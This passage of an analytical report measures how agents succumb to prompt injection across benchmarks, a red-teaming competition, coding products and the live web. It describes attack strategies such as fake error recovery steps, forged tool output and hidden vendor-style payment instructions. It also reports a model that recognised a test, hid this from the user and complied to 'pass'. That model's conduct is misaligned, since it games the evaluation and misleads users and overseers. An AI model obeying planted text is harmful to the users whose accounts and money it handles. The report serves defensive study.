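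Other training methods achieve high security scores but differ in how they handle injected text. *SecFid*, a university study of such defenses, tested defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 574 examples that had hijacked the undefended model. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore an injection, was secure in 99.3% of them. Defensive Tokens, which adds optimized tokens to the input, was secure in 98.1%. SecAlign processed the injected text as data in 54% of the examples and dropped it in 37%, while Defensive Tokens processed it as data in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

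This difference could matter a lot for vendor advice. An agent that drops instructions from an error report can't be hijacked by them, but it may also fail to tell the developer that the report recommends a fix. Attack success rate alone would make all of the defenses in *SecFid* look nearly perfect. Across 252 tool-use scenarios, their security ranged from 94% to 100%, but their fidelity, which reflects how well the defended model still handles embedded instructions as data, ranged from 32% to 73%.

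### The public red-teaming competition

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because human attackers keep adapting, unlike a fixed test. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes and took place on a platform owned by Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming tools and protection for agents.

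The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a graphical interface. Each scenario fixed the user's task, the harmful action and the place where the entrant could plant text, such as a product review or a code comment. Entrants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call tools several times. The organizers hid the models' names, turned off any filters that vendors had added, and disabled extended reasoning for most models.

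Of the roughly 272,000 attempts against the 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The models in between included Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Kimi K2 (4.8%), as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which were toward the lower end. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so about 60 succeeded, spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

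The organizers used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an LLM judge to score whether its final reply hid the planted instruction and, in some scenarios, also misled the user. An attack had to pass both checks in 32 of the 41 scenarios. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge.

The concealment requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts, roughly four times its published rate. An agent that runs a stranger's command and then tells the user has still failed to honor a stated trust boundary, although the user has a chance to limit the damage.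 Even the 2% may be too low, because entrants requested a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, and the rest count as failed attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, since real attackers know less about the conversation. That claim seems too strong, because the rates include many discarded drafts. When the organizers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

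Every model was also tested against all 2,679 selected attacks. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. Vulnerability depended more on who had trained the model than on how capable it was. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test but quite different attack success rates.

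*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's site, concludes that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". That claim goes beyond the data, because the selection contained only 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and more than half of them failed against some models. The finding that attacks transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones is better supported. The post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of the company's products.

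The competition also included SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injections. Open-weight models such as this one were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families. The training may still have helped a great deal, but the competition can't show this because it didn't include the same model without that training.

### Reading the system cards

AI companies publish their own injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on injections in agentic systems, according to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An injection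 rate for Fable, Mythos, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 means little without the name of the test, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were switched on.

Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate varies so much with the test that companies could advertise whichever figure suits them. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate is 0.5% per attempt in the competition and 2.5% against the selected attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, rising to 63% over 100 attempts. These figures can all be correct. The competition rate includes discarded drafts, and many of the selected attacks had only beaten weaker models.

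A ranking within one test avoids this problem. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

Attack success also depends on how the planted text reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests when injections were delivered directly in the chat, but that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content. Someone building an agent needs the tool result, since the chat result could be falsely reassuring. Gros and Gleave found a similar difference when they tested a warning on GPT-5.4.

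OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The note is about alignment tests, but it applies equally to an injection benchmark on which no attacks succeeded.

### Trained models with a rule in the system prompt

Guo and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of training from that of the system prompt. They tested GPT-5 Mini before and after hierarchy training, with and without several other defenses. One defense stated the instruction ranking in the system prompt, and another repeated the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking message.

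Most of the defenses made the original model more robust. After training, they brought only small gains and a larger loss of capability, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. A developer who adds a ranking to the system prompt of a well-trained model may therefore gain little. But the trained model already averaged about 94% on these tests, which left little room for improvement, and the attacks were not revised to counter the added defenses. The output monitor didn't help much against the fixed attacks either, but it greatly slowed an attacker that could adapt.

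The added text also restated only a ranking that the model had just learned. A specific instruction, such as a ban on running commands from error reports, might help more because it would give the model new information. Many of the tests were about passwords, secret answers and conflicts between the system message and the user, so they provide little evidence about vendor advice in tool results.

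The competition did include planted text that resembled the output of trusted services. Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of about four per attempt:

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake error with a recovery procedure | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| Forged output from a tool or service | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Planted text inside legitimate content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
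| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Openly overriding the rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |

Fake errors and forged outputs did about as well as open overrides. This suggests only weakly that vendor-like text has no special advantage, because the categories overlap and entrants chose which strategy to use on which model. Skilled entrants may also have preferred certain strategies, and the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts. The competition also did not run the same attacks with and without a distrust instruction in the system prompt.

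To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the same model before and after hierarchy training, with and without a distrust instruction, using planted text in a vendor's format. A company could run this test on its own models before release. Outsiders could run it on SecAlign 70B and the Llama model it was built on, since the weights of both are public, as are the *IH-Challenge* tasks.

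## Why a laboratory success rate differs from a deployed one

If attacks on a model succeed 20% of the time in a benchmark, the share of planted texts that harm a user in deployment is probably much lower, because the benchmark places the text where the agent will find it and usually doesn't require anyone to approve what the agent does next. But a benchmark can also understate the danger, for example if its attacks are fixed and a real attacker would keep revising them.

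### Four conditions for harm

A planted text does harm only if the agent reads it, tries to act on it and has permission to do so, and the action then has its effect. For a single session,

The probability that injected text causes harm is the product of four probabilities: that the agent reads the text, that it tries to act if it reads the text, that the harness allows the action if the agent tries it, and that the action works if allowed.

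Suppose an agent reads planted text in 1% of its sessions and tries to act on it 20% of the time. The harness allows half of those actions, and 80% of the allowed ones work. The chance of harm is then 0.08% per session, which is 250 times smaller than the 20% that would be measured on a benchmark. But a company whose agent handles 100,000 sessions a day would still have about 80 harmful sessions a day.

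Most benchmarks measure only how often the agent tries to act on text it has read. INJECAGENT gives the agent a result that already contains the planted text, and LogJack never runs the commands it records. AgentDojo and INFUSE let actions change a simulated account or a container, but generally grant permission in advance. INFUSE also sends stolen data to dead-end addresses. Nguyen and colleagues note that the same attacks might fail in a real deployment, depending on what outbound traffic the network controls allow.

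In the Amazon benchmark, the attacker is someone like a vendor or a buyer, who doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do and so can't ensure that the agent reaches the decision the attack targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each attack with a task that does reach that decision. Their 17.0% is a good estimate of how often agents go wrong in that situation, but it doesn't measure how often the situation arises. For example, a buyer who plants a false refund amount gains nothing if the marketplace uses its agent only to sort incoming letters.

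### Replaying attacks in Claude Code and Codex

The main INFUSE results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a bare harness in which the model runs one shell command per turn. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, give the model several structured tools instead. To test whether attacks carry over, Nguyen and colleagues took task-and-attack pairs that had succeeded in the bare harness and replayed them in the two products with the same model, task and planted text. Of 456 replays, 102 (22.4%) succeeded.

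| Harness and model | Pairs replayed | Succeeded again (95% interval) | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% (14.3 to 47.6) | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 18.9% (12.9 to 26.7) | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 35.7% (26.9 to 45.6) | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 21.2% (14.8 to 29.4) | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 Nano | 43 | 9.3% (3.7 to 21.6) | 46.5% |
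| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% (8.3 to 28.5) | 56.0% |

Some of the 78% of attacks that failed in the products would also have failed if replayed in the original harness, because every replayed pair had already succeeded once and some of those successes were luck. If 100 pairs each have a 40% chance of success on every run, about 40 succeed on the first run. Replaying those 40 in the same harness produces about 16 successes, so the attack appears 60% less effective although nothing has changed.

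The effect in INFUSE should be smaller than in this example, because Nguyen and colleagues set the models to their least random setting. They warn, however, that this doesn't guarantee identical outputs from models that companies host. The LLM judge is also somewhat random. When it scored 388 recorded runs a second time, its verdict matched the first on only 90.2% of them. If it had first flagged about a fifth of those runs, the rate across the whole benchmark, then roughly a quarter of the flagged runs would lose the label on the second scoring.

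Nguyen and colleagues don't report a replay in the original harness, which would have shown how much of the drop was luck. As a rough guide, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran worked again on the same models at least half the time. If half of the INFUSE pairs would also have succeeded again in the original harness, the change of harness cut attack success from 50% to 22%, still a large reduction of about 55%.

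Some of this reduction may have come from agents that could barely work in Claude Code or Codex. GPT-4o-mini, which accounts for more than half of the replays, completed 62.6% of users' tasks under attack in the bare harness, but only 20.5% in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex. The mix of tasks differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap. An agent that can't use its tools may never open the file containing the planted text, and developers wouldn't deploy it anyway. Without GPT-4o-mini, 54 of 216 replays succeeded (25%).

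The test also leaves out attacks that failed in the bare harness but might succeed in a product. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the original success rate on this group of attacks was 9.5%. If 28% of those successes carry over, they contribute 2.7 points to the rate in Claude Code. If 5% of the attacks that failed in the bare harness succeed in Claude Code, they add 4.5 points, for a total of 7.2%. Claude Code could then be nearly as vulnerable as the bare harness, even though most of the attacks that worked in the bare harness no longer do.

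Nguyen and colleagues replayed the same 90 pairs in Claude Code and Codex, using GPT-4o-mini in both. The attack succeeded in 22.2% of pairs in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52), so it gives no good reason to think that either product is safer. The results do show that some attacks that work in a research harness also work in a product, and that the success rate in one harness is a poor estimate of the rate in another.

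### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Many test agents can act without asking a user for approval. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from a security company, describes a test agent that could make payments. Zscaler told the agent to operate independently and gave it no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure. A product that asks its user before every payment would presumably lose less money with the same model.

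How much less depends on how often the harness asks and how often people refuse. If the harness approves a share *a* of planted actions automatically, and people reject a share *r* of the rest, the share that goes through is

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

If a system automatically approves 70% of the planted actions and people catch half of the rest, 85% go through. If it automatically approves 10% and people still catch half of the rest, 55% go through. If a user has switched on automatic approval for everything, the success rate matches the laboratory rate, at least for this condition.

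*r* is hard to guess, but it is unlikely to be high when the planted text fits the task. None of the 15 people in Kao and colleagues' user study noticed the planted instructions in setup guides. The inflated refund in the Amazon benchmark would look like an ordinary step to anyone who didn't open the order record.

In the Amazon benchmark, the two defenses that automatically check tool calls blocked only 11 of 173 harmful calls. All 11 blocks came from checks on values, such as an amount. The checks on which tool the agent could use blocked none, because the attacks misused tools that the task required.

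Nguyen and colleagues also tested two automatic permission checks, adapted to shell commands, on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, they found no clear difference in attack success with and without the check. In the tenth, attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1% with a check based on the published system Progent. The same check also cut GPT-4o-mini's task success from 54% to 17%. The attack results may understate how well the checks work, because the LLM judge counts partial compliance and so could have counted runs in which the agent decided to obey but the check stopped the command. The useful measure for a permission system is how often the harm occurred.

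Permission prompts probably make success rates lower in deployment than in the laboratory, and the difference should be greatest for actions that look out of place. A developer can much more easily refuse a strange payment during a coding task than a package that appears to fix the error they asked about.

### Model versions

By the time researchers publish a success rate, users have often moved to another model. Usually this helps, since companies now train their main models to resist injections, but newer versions aren't always safer. In INFUSE, the attack success rate, as scored by the judge, was about half as high for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5. For Google's small Flash-Lite models, it rose from 17.6% for version 2.5 to 41.9% for version 3.1. The rate measured by programmed checks rose similarly, from 15.3% to 36.2%. The two Flash-Lite models were tested on somewhat different sets of cases,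 but that seems unlikely to account for a doubling.

A change in training alone can substantially change how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues ran 400 pairs on SecAlign 70B and on Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on. Attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time against SecAlign and 29.6% against the original. For the 8B versions, the rates were 11.5% and 25.8%. Someone who knew only that a product runs "a Llama model" could therefore be wrong about its vulnerability by a factor of almost four.

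Nguyen and colleagues accessed several models through names that point to the latest version, so a later run may test a different version even under the same full name.

### Surrounding filters

Benchmarks usually test the model without the filters that companies add, so laboratory attack success rates are too high for products with good filters. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes an approach that combines several defenses. The benefit depends on the filter. On INFUSE's vulnerable subset, two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced attack success only from 58.2% to about 44%. Both were developed for chat safety, and an order buried in terminal output doesn't look much like a harmful chat message.

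How well a filter works also depends on the kind of planted text. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed sample of two models, their filter completely removed 78% to 85% of plain requests, but only 26% to 34% of texts that gave false facts or misinterpreted a recorded value. Across all five models, the filter cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4% for plain requests, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false facts.

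To allow for filters, a developer has to reduce laboratory success rates by different amounts for different kinds of injected text. The reduction should be large for crude orders, but it may be quite small for a false statement in the style of vendor advice, which contains little that a filter can detect.

### Fixed, adaptive and selected attacks

Testing with a fixed set of texts underestimates what a persistent attacker can do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant gave in to under 1% of ordinary attacks, but it failed in 96.7% of scenarios when the attacker could keep revising. INFUSE's 56 attacks are all fixed, which Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation. Google's security team seems to expect the same pattern in its own products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem "you “solve”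 and move on".

Real attackers often have less feedback than researchers. Someone who hides text on a web page can't read the reasoning of an agent that ignored it. They learn something only if a successful attack produces a signal, such as a payment or a message to a server they control. Some apparently try many versions at once. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team described a single scam page with 24 injection attempts, which the attacker had labeled by technique in the page's code.

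Researchers also choose attacks that work and tasks on which they succeed, which raises laboratory rates. INFUSE's vulnerable subset had three times the attack success rate of the whole benchmark. Across the whole benchmark, the rate ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical writing task, so the choice of tasks can change the result more than tenfold. A skilled attacker would also choose what works, so the higher rate may be the right one to use when planning for that threat.

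Text that nobody selected for its success gives a better estimate of how often ordinary attackers succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used a random sample of 100 different planted texts from real web pages. The researchers gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Closed models such as GPT followed it in five of 800 runs.

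These rates are low partly because some runs failed. When the model received a page's raw HTML, 20.3% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long. Summarizing is also easier to protect than a task with tools, since the model can do little besides write the summary. Still, the gap between 1.6% and the rates in INFUSE suggests that most of the injected text now on the web is much weaker than what researchers write.

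### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may produce the output it predicts the tester wants. The forum experiment that planted a meaningless phrase in tool results gave an example. Qwen3.5, a large model, identified the text as a prompt injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 runs. It never told the user, and it complied 39 times. In some runs, it reasoned that answering the user's weather question would fail the evaluation and that printing the phrase would pass.

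When the experimenter entered the same text by hand in a terminal, the model guessed that the test called for a refusal, and refused. This comparison is suggestive, but the model might have behaved differently just because a pasted transcript looks like a document to analyze, while an agent in a real run is in the middle of the conversation. A model's written reasoning also isn't a reliable record of why it acted.

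Suspicion doesn't always lead to compliance. Another model in the experiment, MiniMax M3, noticed the injection in 81 of 87 runs, warned the user in 32 and complied in only five. No fixed adjustment can correct the laboratory rate, because suspicion can make it too high or too low. Qwen3.5's rate was probably too high. A model that behaves carefully whenever it suspects a safety test would have a rate that is too low.

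A distrust instruction could widen the gap between laboratory and deployed success rates, because a system prompt that warns about malicious tool results may also lead the model to treat the task as an injection test. Part of the warning's apparent benefit would then disappear in deployments where the model did not treat the task as a test, or where the warning had become routine. This is speculation, but it would be fairly easy to check by adding the warning to realistic tasks with no obvious test phrase. The Amazon cases are less obviously tests, because their harmful outcomes are ordinary amounts, recipients and messages.

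### Attempts on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also provides the best count of injection attempts. Its main source was half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, the researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Two other sources, which index servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

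Most of these injections had little to do with hijacking an agent for profit. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 to expose AI bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Site operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages. Just 1.8% came from users, in places such as forum comments. The Sentry attack was similar to these in that a stranger wrote on somebody else's site.

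The count probably misses many injections that imitate vendor advice. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as ones telling a model to ignore its instructions, but a false repair step written in a vendor's usual style needs no such phrase. This search method partly explains why 99% of the injections they found openly tried to override the model's task. The count also leaves out private email, support tickets and error reports, which Common Crawl doesn't contain.

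Google also searched Common Crawl for injections, in a study it published in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, had Gemini classify the results and then had people check them. Most of the initial matches were educational material about injections. The real ones included pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google judged the malicious ones unsophisticated and thought a command to delete a user's files was unlikely to succeed. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

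The security company Forcepoint reported live examples in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for agents. That is an exaggeration for now, at eight pages in a million, but an average over the whole web can understate agents' exposure because agents don't choose pages at random and attackers can work to get their pages into search results.

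### Agents that acted and people who lost money

Palo Alto Networks says that attackers are actively using injections, but defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed, so it rates an attack's severity by what the attacker intended. A page that tries to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. One scam page contained 24 injection attempts meant to get an AI system to approve an advertisement for military-style glasses. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

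One of the two live campaigns in Zscaler's report used text that closely resembled vendor advice. The attackers built a documentation page for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords to make it appear in searches about installation problems. Hidden text presented a $3 license as the routine way to fix an error. An agent seeking help with that error would have an apparent reason to pay.

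In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in Zscaler's own sandbox with no real money, although Zscaler says the result demonstrates "measurable real-world impact". The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier scams. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

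The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models took the fake site for the real one when Zscaler also gave them the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. One mistake in each of these two setups is too few to rank the models, but the results fit the other evidence that agents do better when they have something to check against.

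Later accounts of this case reported attempts as actual harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorized payments and led to financial losses. Zscaler's report documents the attempts and the sandbox payments, but no victim. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could count laboratory results as thefts.

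In Tenet's Sentry test, more than 100 agents outside a laboratory acted on planted text. That is stronger evidence than the web studies provide that deployed agents do this, but Tenet planted the text itself. Confirming a criminal case would require the victim's records of what the agent read and did next. Researchers who scan web pages don't have those records, and companies that do may prefer not to publish them, so the lack of confirmed victims in the web studies is weak evidence that there are none.
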